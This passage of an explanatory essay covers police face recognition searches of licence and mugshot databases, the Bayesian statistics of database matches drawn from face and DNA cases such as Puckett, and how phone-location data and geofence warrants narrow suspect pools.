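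A licence record also lists sex, birth date and address, which the police can use to shorten the results. Sex and age add little because a face match already reflects them. Address is more useful. If a fifth of the state's people live within reach of the shop, keeping only those people reduces the expected number of strangers from 1 to about 0.2. But this would also discard the robber if he drove in from another city or never reported a move, so it is safer to use the address to decide whom to check first. American licences usually list height too, which investigators can compare with the robber's height, estimated from the shop counter.

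People who have never been arrested run no risk of being wrongly matched in a mugshot search, unless a photograph is misfiled, but in a licence search they run the same risk as everybody else. At Florida's 2016 rate of 8,000 searches a month and a false match rate of one in 10 million, each person on file would have about a 1% chance per year of wrongly appearing in search results. In a registry of 10 million people, that would mean about 96,000 false matches a year.

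Mugshot databases can include people who were never convicted. Garvie and colleagues describe Chris Wilson, a Florida student arrested for trespass at a 2016 protest. Prosecutors dropped the charge, but his mugshot had probably entered two face databases and would stay there unless a court ordered its removal. Police arrest Black Americans at higher rates than others, so mugshot databases probably contain a disproportionate number of them. A licence registry spreads the risk of a false match more evenly.

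### The law in late 2026

No general US federal statute sets conditions for police face searches. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act restricts the release of licence records but makes an exception for law enforcement, and FBI officials told the GAO that states could rely on that exception to share photographs. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, September 2026) describes a bill that would require explicit permission from Congress for federal biometric systems.

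States differ widely in how they use face recognition on licence photos. EFF's guide, from about 2020, reported that New Hampshire law barred its licensing office from using face recognition and that California's office did not use it. New York used it to detect fraud but refused searches for police. Washington state has required a court order for requests since 2018 (Bajak, 2019, *Activists Worry About Potential Abuse of Face Scans for ICE*). By 2022, six states that had run searches for ICE had barred their licensing offices from doing so for civil immigration enforcement. Utah's law remains in use, and the Utah Motor Vehicle Enforcement Division's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2025) requires investigators to get a supervisor's approval and submit a written request. Montana requires police to report their use every year, and the Montana Department of Justice's *Facial Recognition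 for Government Use Act* (2025) is one such report to legislators.

A ban on face searches does not stop agencies from using a licence registry in other ways. Washington's governor ordered state agencies in 2017 not to help with immigration enforcement, and the licensing office later stopped running face searches for that purpose. But DHS could still look up drivers through a State Police network, and American Dragnet found that DHS queries on that network rose from about 394,000 in 2016 to 1.1 million in 2019. These lookups start from a name or another detail on file, so they cannot identify a stranger's face, but they can supply the address and photograph of someone already identified through another face database.

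The EU's AI Act bans live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for certain serious cases. For searches of recorded images, it requires police to get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, but exempts the first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. The shop search would probably qualify for this exemption. The rules on recorded images were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. A separate ban on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping took effect in February 2025. National law determines whether police can search passport or licence photographs at all.

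Britain had no statute on police face recognition when its government opened a consultation on one in December 2025. Police relied on their general powers, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law. They already searched photographs of people taken into custody, and the government planned to extend these searches to passport and licence photographs. Some forces were already searching passport photographs. The campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International reported in 2025 that these searches had risen from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Australia is also opening licence photographs to face matching. *NSW opens driver photo database to Commonwealth face matching* (McConvey, 2026) reported that New South Wales had changed its law to let its driver photographs into the national system.

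### The dispute over searching everyone

Police defend these searches mainly with solved cases. Utah's department lists a bank robbery in which a photograph from a suspect's phone produced a match, and a sexual assault in which an analyst identified the man in a picture. In a fraud case, the woman in the matching licence photograph was wearing the same coat as in the photograph used for the search. In KSL's *How facial recognition solves crimes in Utah*, an official describes a passport-fraud suspect for whom analysts found two other identities. Searches can also identify victims. ICE's investigators say they often find images of possible victims they cannot identify by other means.

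These cases show that the searches can work, but not how often they do. Utah's department reported a match in only 6.4% of searches, and it does not learn whether its matches lead to convictions.

Supporters also argue that a registry is useful only if it is complete. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reported that Daniel Thatcher, the senator who sponsored Utah's law, refused to let drivers opt out because he thought that would make the database essentially meaningless. He gave the example of someone getting a fake ID, who would have every reason to opt out. His argument is strong for duplicate checks but weaker for the shop search, because a registry missing a tenth of drivers would still usually include the robber.

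In response to privacy concerns, FBI official Kimberly Del Greco told Congress that agents can search the photographs only as part of an active investigation or an assessment, according to the Inquirer's *Watchdog says FBI has access to about 640M photographs*. This is a loose limit, because an assessment is an early inquiry that agents can open without evidence of a crime.

Critics object first that licence photographs are being used for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Sharon Bradford Franklin, of the think tank New America, told Consumer Reports that when one agency lawfully collects data for a specific reason, that does not entitle others to use it. The objection is strongest for immigrants. Utah, Vermont and Washington offered licences to people living in the country illegally, and then ran searches of those photographs for ICE. Alvaro Bedoya, who co-wrote the 2016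 Georgetown study, said that the states had asked these people to come out of the shadows and that ICE had then used the licences to find them. Utah's officials replied that every ICE search there concerned a possible criminal suspect. Even so, immigrants who fear such searches may stop applying for licences, which would leave more unlicensed drivers on the road and make the registry less complete.

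The other main objection is that police can use the same registry to identify people they do not suspect of anything. In Cheltenham Township, Pennsylvania, officers photographed people in a car park outside an alleged gang member's court hearing and used face recognition to look for other gang members. Garvie and colleagues found 52 agencies that had used face recognition, of which only one had a policy expressly forbidding officers to use it to track people's political or religious activity.

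A supporter can reply that the program discards nearly every comparison immediately and that no officer sees those faces. That answers much of the worry about being in the gallery, apart from false matches, but it does not help the people in the car park, whose faces were the probes. Garvie and colleagues proposed that police search mugshots by default, after removing those of people never convicted, and get a court order based on probable cause before searching licences, except in fraud cases. In the shop case, getting an order would take some time but probably not stop the police, since the frame shows the crime. Utah's written test is quicker and would also exclude most of the people in the car park, but it relies on state employees to refuse police requests.

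## What a match found by searching a database proves

Suppose the police search the shop frame against 10 million licence photographs and the program returns one name. The chance that this person is the robber depends on the program's error rates, FNIR and FPIR, and on coverage, the probability that the robber is in the registry. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the three to give that chance.

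### Odds before and after a match

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the candidate is the person sought than if not. Bayes' rule says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so we can do the sum in bits:

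log₂(odds after) = log₂(odds before) + log₂(likelihood ratio)

On this scale, 0 bits means even odds. Each added bit doubles the odds, and each bit taken away halves them.

Suppose a program recognises 90% of people in frames like this one and falsely matches one stranger in 1,000. A match has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.001 = 900, or 9.8 bits. If a tip has already narrowed the pool to ten equally likely men, each starts at odds of 1 to 9, or −3.2 bits. A match raises one man's odds to 100 to 1, a 99% chance.

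Now suppose there is no tip, and the robber has a 50% chance of being in the registry. If everyone on file is equally likely to be him, each person starts with about a 1 in 20 million chance of being the robber, or −24.3 bits. The same match raises that chance only to about 1 in 22,000. The match is as informative as before, but about 10,000 other people in the registry would also match.

### When the returned name is right

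If there were 1,000 crimes like the shop robbery, with a coverage of 50%, an FNIR of 10% and an FPIR of 1%, the registry would contain 500 of the robbers, and the program would return 450 of them. It would return a stranger in five of the searches for the other 500. The police would get 455 names, of which 450, or 98.9%, would be right.

With no threshold, the program puts somebody first in all 1,000 searches. If it ranks the right person first for 90% of the robbers on file, 450 of the 1,000 names are right. The results are much worse when coverage is only 10%:

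| Coverage | Threshold | Names | Right names | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | FPIR of 1% | 455 | 450 | 98.9% |
| 50% | None | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
| 10% | FPIR of 1% | 99 | 90 | 90.9% |
| 10% | None | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

A name returned by the search with a threshold has a likelihood ratio of (1 − FNIR)/FPIR = 0.9/0.01 = 90, or 6.5 bits. With 50% coverage, the odds start even and rise to 90 to 1. With 10% coverage, they start at 1 to 9 and rise to 10 to 1.

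A program with no threshold always returns a name, so getting one adds 0 bits of information about whether the robber is on file. The chance that the top name is right is coverage × (1 − FNIR), so even a perfect program could not raise it above the coverage.

The figures for searches with a threshold depend on error rates measured on similar pictures. If a poor frame causes the program to miss 40% of people on file and return a stranger for 10% of people not on file, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 6. The share of returned names that are correct is then 86% at 50% coverage and 40% at 10% coverage. The figures also assume that the police do not lower the threshold until the search returns someone.

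For simplicity, the table uses the same FNIR for both settings, although a threshold adds misses. It also leaves out searches that miss a robber on file and return a stranger instead. Including them lowers 98.9% to 98.8%.

An empty result is informative too. At 50% coverage, it reduces the chance that the robber is on file from 50% to about 9%.

### Estimating whether the person is on file

Coverage is usually the least certain of these numbers. Police can estimate it from past cases, but Utah's search results suggest that it may differ greatly between a local robber and a person sought by a federal agency.

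Pangelinan and colleagues tested whether the search itself could provide evidence that the person is in the gallery. They ran each search on ten versions of one program, which differed only in the random values from which training started, and checked whether all ten ranked the same person first. The gallery held one mugshot each of 12,926 Black men. With sharp probe images, all ten versions agreed in 99.9% of searches for men in the gallery and 5.7% of searches for men who were not. With probe images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, those rates fell to 27.7% and 1.9%.

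Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 18 for sharp probes and 15 for very poor ones, or about four bits in either case. At 10% coverage, agreement on a sharp probe would raise the chance that the robber is on file to about 66%. By contrast, a fixed threshold chosen for good photographs recognised fewer than 2% of the men on file from badly degraded probes. The method is promising, but a licence registry is hundreds of times larger than this gallery.

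*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* uses the ranking of the top candidate's other photographs as another clue. If the candidate is the right person, those photographs should also rank high. This clue suits registries that keep old photographs.

### The dispute over DNA searches

Forensic scientists argued about this problem in the 1990s, when police began searching databases of DNA profiles. A DNA profile records a person's variants at a set of places in the genome called markers. The match probability is the chance that an unrelated person has the same profile.

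In 1992 a committee of the US National Research Council advised that, after a database search found a match, laboratories should test additional DNA markers and present only those in court. A second committee found this impractical because a small sample might not have enough markers left. Its 1996 report advised multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles searched. If the match probability is one in a million and the database holds 1,000 profiles, the result is one in 1,000. The committee compared a search to tossing 20 coins repeatedly. Twenty heads on the first try would suggest that the coins are biased, but with enough tries fair coins will also all land heads.

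In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, Balding and Donnelly (1996) replied that the court is judging one suspect, not the database. The evidence is that his profile matches and the others searched do not. Since the search has ruled out other possible sources, the DNA evidence is slightly stronger than if police had tested only him.

They imagined a database of everyone on earth in which exactly one person matches. That person must be the source, barring laboratory errors, yet under the committee's reasoning the match would be worthless because a search of everyone was certain to produce one. They also pointed out that a defence lawyer could demand a database search after police had found a suspect by other means, then argue that the absence of other matches weakened the case.

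Donnelly and Friedman called both committees "badly mistaken" in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*. The argument continued in 2002, when Balding wrote in *The DNA database search controversy* that the 1996 report conflicted with the views of many statisticians in the field.

The two sides were largely answering different questions, as the algebra in *Forensic identification* (2012) makes clear. Let n be the number of profiles searched and p the match probability. For the claim that the source is somewhere in the database, a single match has a likelihood ratio of 1/(n × p), which is the committee's figure. For the claim that this particular person is the source, it is about 1/p, but he starts with only his own small share of the prior probability. If everyone in the database is equally likely to be the source, both routes lead to the same answer:

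odds that a single match is right = 1/(n × p) × coverage/(1 − coverage)

This is the same formula as for the face search, with n × p in place of FPIR and no allowance for misses.

Combining the larger likelihood ratio with the larger starting odds is a mistake. Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, multiplies 1/p by the odds that the source is anywhere in the database. Reading the product as the odds that the matching person is the source overstates those odds by a factor of n. Newborn babies could not have committed the crime, so their prior odds are zero and remain zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. This answers Pawitan's other objection, that the Bayesian likelihood ratio stays high even for a database of newborns.

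The formula also shows that a larger database can make a single match less reliable. With the match probability fixed, doubling the database improves reliability only if the odds of coverage more than double. In the earlier comparison, moving from 500,000 mugshots to 10 million licences made the database 20 times larger but the odds of coverage only about nine times higher. At a false match rate of one in 10 million, a search that returned exactly one person would be right 88% of the time with the mugshots and 72% with the licences.

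### The Puckett case

In 1972 a man murdered Diana Sylvester, a nurse, in her San Francisco apartment. Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010) describes how police reopened the case in 2003 and compared a degraded DNA sample with California's database of 338,000 convicted offenders. The laboratory could read only five and a half of the usual 13 markers. The search returned one man, John Puckett, who was about 70 and had convictions for sexual violence.

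The jury heard that a random person had a one in 1.1 million chance of matching. Multiplying that chance by the size of the database, as the 1996 committee advised, gives about one in three. The judge called that figure "essentially irrelevant" and barred the defence from mentioning it or saying that a database search had led police to Puckett. The jury convicted him, and jurors said the one in 1.1 million figure had been pivotal, according to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics*.

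One in 1.1 million is the chance that an innocent person would match. One in three is the chance that the search would have found somebody if the killer was not in the database. Neither is the chance that Puckett was innocent, and treating the first as the chance that a matching person is innocent is the "prosecutor's fallacy". If the killer had a 50% chance of being in the database and everyone in it was equally likely to be him, the match was 76% likely to be right. If he had a 10% chance of being in it, the figure is 27%, and at 90% it is 97%.

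But not everyone on file was equally likely to be the killer. Many of the 338,000 were probably women or had been children in 1972, and the 1996 committee allowed counting only the relevant part of a database. If a tenth of the people on file could have been the killer, the one-in-three chance falls to about one in 33. Puckett's 1977 convictions, for raping two women and sexually assaulting a third, made him a more likely suspect than most.

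Other evidence pointed away from him. None of the 26 fingerprints from the apartment were his, and photographs from the 1970s showed him without the beard and curly hair that Sylvester's landlady had described. The original main suspect, Robert Baker, did fit her description. He had sexually assaulted a woman four blocks away two weeks before the murder, and in his van police found a parking ticket spattered with blood of Sylvester's type. The judge kept the evidence about Baker from the jury as well.

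The judge had a point about the one-in-three figure, since it does not measure the evidence against Puckett in particular. But jurors who do not know about a database search will assume that police had some other reason to suspect the defendant, and so will start with odds of guilt that are far too high. Puckett's jurors needed to know how police had found him, whichever statistic they heard.

The opposite mistake is the "defendant's fallacy". If 100 people in a city share a profile, a defence lawyer may argue that the defendant has only a 1% chance of being the source. That ignores whatever other evidence led police to him. But if police found him through a database search and have no other evidence, the argument can be close to correct.

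Coincidental DNA matches happen. In Britain, a six-marker profile from a robbery matched Raymond Easton, who lived 170 miles away and had a solid alibi. The chance of a random person matching was one in 37 million, but multiplying by the size of the database gives a one in 57 chance of a coincidental match. In Chicago in 2004, six markers from a burglary matched Diane Myers, who had been in jail at the time.

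Washington Monthly also cites a search of Arizona's 65,000 profiles that found 122 pairs of people who shared at least nine markers, although the official chance of such a match was about one in 750 million. This is weaker evidence against the official figure than it seems, because the profiles form 2.1 billion pairs and there are 715 ways to choose nine markers from 13. A search should therefore find many such pairs even if the figure is correct.

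### Why a face search excludes so few people

Balding and Donnelly's main point also applies to faces. The court must judge one person, and the size of the gallery affects the prior odds, not the resemblance between two photographs. Their claim that a search strengthens the case by ruling out everyone else is much weaker for faces.

A low face recognition score does not rule a person out the way a DNA profile that clearly differs from the sample does. NIST notes that the low score may come from a poor picture of the right person. A human examiner can declare that two photographs show different people, or that a picture is too poor to use, but nobody examines the photographs of the millions of people the program leaves off the list.

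In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated pictures of 4,991 artificial people and tested eight face recognition programs on them. At a threshold where one in 1,000 pairs of different people matched, a commercial program that forensic laboratories use missed 17.1% of pairs showing the same person in simulated security-camera stills and 44.0% in simulated video. A failure to match in such video therefore reduces the odds that a person is the one filmed only to about 44% of what they were, a loss of 1.2 bits.

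The appendix to Balding and Donnelly's paper gives a formula for the effect of excluding others. With no false exclusions, the odds against the person who matched rise by a factor of 1/(1 − coverage). If the search misses a share m of the people on file, the factor falls to 1/(1 − coverage + coverage × m):

| Coverage | No misses, as with good DNA | 10% missed | 40% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
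| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 10 | 2.5 |

Even a face database of everyone on earth would not make a match certain. If a search with no threshold failed to rank the right person first 10% of the time, the top name would be wrong that often.

Another of their arguments is also weaker for faces. They compare two cases. In one, a shaky eyewitness leads police to a suspect whose DNA then matches. In the other, a DNA search leads police to the suspect, and they find the same eyewitness afterwards. They argue that the evidence is equally strong in either order, as long as the DNA and the eyewitness are independent. They usually are, but a face search and an eyewitness are not, because both rely on the robber's appearance.

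The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, lists three ways a DNA match can be wrong: a laboratory error, a close relative or a coincidence. The equivalents in a face search are a misfiled photograph, a twin or sibling, and an unrelated lookalike. Even a correct DNA match may have an innocent explanation. In one case, police found a homeless man's DNA on a murdered millionaire's fingernails, probably because the same paramedics had treated both men. The shop frame is better evidence in this respect because it shows the robber emptying the till, so correctly identifying him also proves what he did.

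### From a similarity score to a likelihood ratio

Many programs display their scores in ways that are easy to misread. In a 2019 affidavit published by NACDL, an American association of criminal defence lawyers, Clare Garvie lists formats such as "Match 96.03%", "535.000" and a row of stars. She warns that a score of 99% does not mean a 99% chance that the candidate is the person in the probe image. That chance also depends on how often strangers score as high and on how likely the candidate was to be that person before the search.

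Garvie also describes a case in which police charged a person who had been 319th on the candidate list. Suppose that coverage is 50% and that, when the person sought is on file, the search ranks them between 51st and 500th 1% of the time. The chance that the 319th candidate is the right person is then about one in 90,000, so the case against that candidate would have to rest almost entirely on other evidence.

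Forensic laboratories can convert a score into a likelihood ratio by calibration. A ratio of 1,000 should mean that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the two photographs show the same person than if they show different people. To calibrate the program, laboratories run it on many pairs of photographs, some of the same person and some of different people, and fit a curve that gives the likelihood ratio at each score. They then cap the ratio at the highest value the test data can support.

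This is a score-based method. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) describes the alternative, which models the probability of the measurements themselves instead of reducing them to a similarity score. In principle, that approach can account for whether the features two faces share are common or rare.

The test pairs must resemble the case. Geradts found that when laboratories use one calibration for everyone, the likelihood ratios are too high for some groups and too low for others. On simulated camera stills and video, the ratio was about twice as high as it should have been for the most affected groups, which included South and Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces. It was too low for European faces. The gap between the extremes was about fivefold, or 2.3 bits. The general pattern also appeared in two sets of real photographs, though the gap was much smaller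 in the set with better pictures. Calibrating separately for each group did not improve overall accuracy, and the laboratory would have to decide which group a suspect belongs to.

Lookalikes are a more serious problem for a database search. Between 74% and 84% of the artificial lookalike pairs had a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly supports the conclusion that both faces belong to the same person, and 7% to 9% had one above 100.

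Calibration can still work well. Geradts calibrated the commercial program on artificial camera stills and applied the result to real surveillance pictures of 130 people, after adjusting the scores by comparison with a set of other faces. The likelihood ratio supported the wrong conclusion in only 0.5% of pairs, the same as when calibrating on the real pictures. Geradts chose this adjustment after trying several, so it needs confirmation on other pictures.

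Suppose an expert compares the shop frame with a candidate's licence photograph and reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000, or 10 bits. If the candidate was one of ten men identified by a tip, his odds rise to 111 to 1 in favour. If he came from a search of 10 million people with 50% coverage, his odds rise from −24.3 bits to −14.3, or about one in 20,000. Accounting for the other people's low scores could at most double his chance.

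The face alone would need a likelihood ratio of about 20 million to give even odds that the match is the right person. Geradts used 689,484 pairs of photographs, far too few to support a ratio that high.

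## How phone-location data narrows a pool

The police still need evidence about the shop robber that does not come from his face, and his phone may provide it. Companies record where phones are for billing, maps and advertising, and these records may show which phones were in the shop during the robbery. A phone's location is almost unrelated to its owner's face, so the two sources together provide nearly the sum of the bits of information from each.

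If 20 of the million phones in a region were at the shop, knowing that the person's phone was one of them provides log₂(1,000,000/20) = 15.6 bits of information. How close the police can get to that figure depends on whose records they use.

### Who records where a phone is

A phone company logs the mast and the time whenever a phone connects to its network. Together, these logs cover nearly everyone who carries a phone, but each company has only its own customers. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) notes that Vodafone collects location traces for 20 million people in Britain, about a third of the population. The company usually knows who pays for each phone, but someone else may be carrying it, and a prepaid phone may have no real name attached.

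Mast records are imprecise. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), phone-company records located the suspect about 101 times a day, each time to an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

Google used to keep a much finer record, called Location History, which combined GPS with signals from nearby Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and phone masts. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, it could locate a phone to within about 20 metres about every two minutes, and could show which floor of a building the phone was on. It was off by default. More than 500 million people worldwide had turned it on, but in 2019 only about a third of active Google users had it running. Each record was linked to a Google account, so Google could supply a name, an email address and a phone number.

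A circle with a radius of 20 metres covers about 1,260 square metres. The areas in Carpenter's case were roughly 260 to 8,200 times larger. If people were spread evenly, a Location History point would give 8 to 13 more bits of information than a mast record.

Advertising data comes from ordinary apps. Each phone has an advertising ID, a string of characters that lets advertisers recognise the phone from one app to the next. An app with permission to read the phone's location can send the ID and location to advertising companies, and brokers collect and sell this data. Coverage is uneven because it depends on which apps people install and which permissions they grant. Fog Data Science, a broker that sold to American police departments, advertised data from about 250 million devices. The ID has no name attached, so buyers must work out whose phone it is, usually from where the phone is at night.

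### The search in *Chatrie v. United States*

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had walked over from the church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could learn nothing more about him. On 14 June they got a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to search its Location History records. Google had received its first such warrant in 2016, and by 2020 it was receiving more than 11,000 a year.

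The warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement. Google first searched for devices within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. It gave the police each device's positions during that hour, but not the names of the 19 users.

Officers compared these positions with what they knew about the robbery and chose nine users. Google then supplied two hours of location data for the nine, including places outside the circle, but still no names. Officers chose three of them, and Google provided their names and phone numbers. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area straight afterwards.

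| Step | Users left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with Location History | 500 million | |
| Inside the circle during that hour | 19 | 24.6 |
| Chosen from the first list | 9 | 1.1 |
| Chosen after the two-hour movements | 3 | 1.6 |

The circle contributed less than 24.6 bits of new information, because the police already knew that the robber had been in Midlothian. If 400,000 Location History users lived within reach of the credit union, the first step gave 14.4 new bits, and the other ten only separated the Richmond area from the rest of the world. The figure also depends on the place, since a circle of the same size in the middle of a city might have included 1,000 users and given 5.7 fewer bits.

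At the second and third steps, the bits measure only how much officers shortened the list. The warrant required them to compare the data with the known facts of the crime, but it set no test for who should stay on the list.

The movement of Chatrie's phone singled him out. He arrived shortly before the robbery and left immediately after, which is a rarer pattern than simply being there. Bank customers may also have arrived ten minutes before the robbery, but most of them would probably have stayed to talk to the police. Someone driving past would have crossed the circle in a minute. Identifying this pattern required records of where the phones went, in addition to the circle.

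The search could easily have missed the robber. If he was about as likely as other people to have Location History running, there was only about a one in three chance that he was among the 19 users. The police noticed that he seemed to be on the phone, which raised those odds slightly because it meant he was probably carrying one.

Google's records also did not cover everyone nearby. If a third of the people there had the service on, the 19 users were among nearly 60 people, and the police had no Google record for about 40 of them.

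### Comparing lists from several places

A tower dump is a list of every phone that connected to a given mast during a chosen time. In a busy town it may contain tens of thousands of phones. But if the same man robs several places, the police can get a list for each robbery and look for phones that appear on more than one.

The FBI used this method to catch the "High Country Bandits", two men who robbed 16 banks in Arizona and Colorado in 2009 and 2010. Agents chose four of the most remote banks and asked phone companies for lists of the phones that had used nearby masts. The lists held more than 150,000 numbers. One phone had used masts near three of the four banks, and another had used masts near two.

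To see how much this narrows the pool, suppose the phones came from a region with six million, and each list held a quarter of the 150,000, or 37,500. A randomly chosen phone then has a 1 in 160 chance of being on any one list, so each appearance carries 7.3 bits. If movements were independent, the number of phones on several lists by chance would be:

| Lists a phone is on | Phones expected by chance |
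|---|---|
| Two of the four | 1,400 |
| Three of the four | 6 |
| All four | 0.01 |

By this calculation, six innocent phones would have been on three lists, but agents found only one phone. This is probably because people's movements are not independent. Most people near a remote bank live there and had no reason to visit the other three towns, so coincidences are rarer than the simple formula suggests. Dependence can also make coincidences more common. For example, a delivery driver whose route includes all four towns might appear on every list.

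The choice of remote banks mattered for the same reason. Four city-centre masts would have produced longer lists, and many more people would have had ordinary reasons to be on several of them. The phone that appeared on only two lists would have been poor evidence by itself and needed some other connection to the robberies.

The shop robbery has only one scene. A tower dump might cut a million phones to 5,000, a gain of 7.6 bits, but the police would have no second list to compare it with unless they could link the robber to another crime.

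### How few points single out a trace

A trace is the list of places and times at which a company recorded one phone. The High Country method works because few people share even a handful of places and times, which researchers have confirmed by measuring the overlap.

The best-known study, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), examined 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records gave the time only to the hour and the place only to the nearest mast. Four points picked at random from a person's trace were enough to single out 95% of people, because nobody else's trace contained all four.

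They then made the data coarser by combining neighbouring masts and lengthening the time intervals. The share of people whose traces were unique fell only as roughly the one-tenth power of resolution. Making the data ten times coarser multiplies that share by about 0.79 (10^−0.1), which would take 95% down to about 75%. By the same rule, halving the share would require data about 1,000 times coarser. Coarser data therefore does little to hide anyone whose whereabouts are known at several times.

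The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam objected that such results reflect small datasets. A person who looks unique among a million people may have a match among the next 20 million. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of around 20 million.

Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this objection on three months of records for a million people, again with hourly times and mast locations. They measured the share of people who could be singled out in samples of different sizes. With three points, that share fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. In the full dataset, it was 69% with two points and 98% with four.

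Farzanehfar and colleagues also showed that El Emam's estimate goes wrong because his method assumes each person is either unique or identical to exactly one other person. Suppose 30% of a million people are unique and everyone else has one double. In a random sample of 200,000, four-fifths of the people with a double will seem unique because their double wasn't sampled, so 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% of the sample will seem unique. Farzanehfar and colleagues did find 86% in a sample of that size, using two points, so El Emam's method predicts that 30% of the full million are unique, when the true figure was about 70%.

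The method always gives the lowest figure the sample allows, which is useful as a worst case for someone trying to identify people but a poor forecast.

The researchers had no data on a whole country, so their result for one is less certain. They built a statistical model from how often people use their phones, at what hours, and how they divide their time between places. It estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. I would not rely on the exact figure. Adding people can't make anyone easier to single out, yet the model gave 99% for 20 million people, slightly higher than the 98% the researchers measured for one million.

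When the researchers varied the model's assumptions widely, the share of people who were unique in a dataset of 20 million averaged 88% and never fell below 43%. They also proved that this share falls ever more slowly as a dataset grows. Extending the last measured stretch of the curve as a straight line therefore gives a minimum, which for 60 million people is 22%, or about 13 million people.

The formula for the chance that nobody else fits a description converts these shares into bits. Among a million people, two points (69% unique) carry 21.4 bits, three (93%) carry 23.7 and four (98%) carry 25.6. The third point therefore adds only about 2.4 bits and the fourth about 1.8. People return to the same places, which probably explains much of the drop, since a second evening at home adds little to the first. Farzanehfar and colleagues found that ten locations account for more than 85% of the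 activity in an average trace.

In these tests, the searcher already knows several correct points about one person. The FBI was in that position after four bank robberies. After one shop robbery, the police know only one point and don't know the man's later movements.

### From a trace to a name

A unique location trace does not contain a name, but home and work locations make the name easier to find than it is for most kinds of data. A phone that is at one address at night and another on weekdays points to a small number of people, and property records, voter lists and employers' websites can supply their names. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* treats a phone's most visited places as an identifier for this reason. The top two are likely to be home and work, and the third may be a school or a shop. The risk to each person depends on how many others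 share the same top places.

Estimates vary for how many people could be identified by where they live and work. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites research by Zang and a colleague in which up to 35% of a network's users could be identified from their two most used masts, if their home and work addresses were available. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* cites an analysis of US census data in which pairs of home and work locations singled out only 5% of people. The 5% figure seems to be low because the analysis used census tracts, which have a few thousand residents each. GPS data can often show which building someone is in, so 5% is probably far too low for a broker's records.

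Leaving names off the lists in a geofence search protects people less than it seems to, because a phone can be linked to a home. The two-hour records in Chatrie's case covered places outside the circle, and his phone went to a residential area. If a record ends at a house, officers may be able to work out who lives there before Google gives them a name. Advertising data never comes with names, so the normal way to get a name is to follow the phone home.

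### When the phone points to the wrong person

Each position in Google's data was an estimate, with a radius showing its uncertainty. Google aimed for a 68% chance that the phone was within that radius, so nearly a third of readings with a 20-metre radius would come from phones more than 20 metres away. Readings based on a phone mast rather than GPS or Wi-Fi could be wrong by much more. A phone in a passing car or a neighbouring building can therefore appear to be inside the search area, and a phone that was inside it can be missed.

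A phone that stays put for ten minutes produces about five readings, which together help locate it more accurately than one would. They help less than five independent measurements would, because the same wall or badly mapped Wi-Fi network may shift every reading in the same direction.

The search fails in a different way when the robber leaves his phone at home. His phone is missing from the list, and its location may even seem to give him an alibi. The phones on the list all belong to innocent people, but one of them will still have the most suspicious movements. Publicity about geofence searches probably leads more people who plan their crimes to leave their phones at home.

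Zachary McCoy became a suspect in a 2019 burglary in Gainesville, Florida, even though his phone's location data was accurate. He used a fitness app to record his bicycle rides, and on the day of the burglary he rode past the victim's house three times within an hour because it was on his usual loop. In January 2020, Google told him that the police wanted information from his account and that he had seven days to go to court to block the request. He hired a lawyer, and the police withdrew the warrant.

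Three passes by a house could come from a burglar studying it or a cyclist riding a short circuit. McCoy's records from other days would have shown the same loop. People who live, work or exercise near a crime scene are much more likely to be on the list, so the raw number of bits overstates the case against them.

In Jorge Molina's case, someone else was carrying the phone logged in to his account. Police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested him in December 2018 for a murder committed that March. Google's data had placed a device logged in to his account near the shooting, and a camera had filmed a white Honda like his. He spent nearly a week in jail before the police released him. They later arrested his mother's former boyfriend, who had sometimes driven Molina's car and had apparently used a phone still logged in to Molina's account.

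The other man had access to both the car and the phone, so if he was the killer, both would point to Molina. They therefore shouldn't have been treated as two separate pieces of evidence against Molina. Checking where Molina's own phone was that night would have been a better test than adding up the bits of information from each.

Most innocent people on these lists never find out. If Chatrie acted alone, the police saw an hour of movements for 18 other people, two hours for eight of them, and the names of two. Google (2026), in a brief to the Supreme Court, described much broader warrants. One covered more than 1,000 people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico, and another sought data on everyone in large parts of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days. Courts sided with Google against both.

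Starting in 2022, Google objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants as too broad. Police never replied to over 2,500 of these objections. They may have found some offenders another way, but the lack of replies suggests that many of the searches were not essential.

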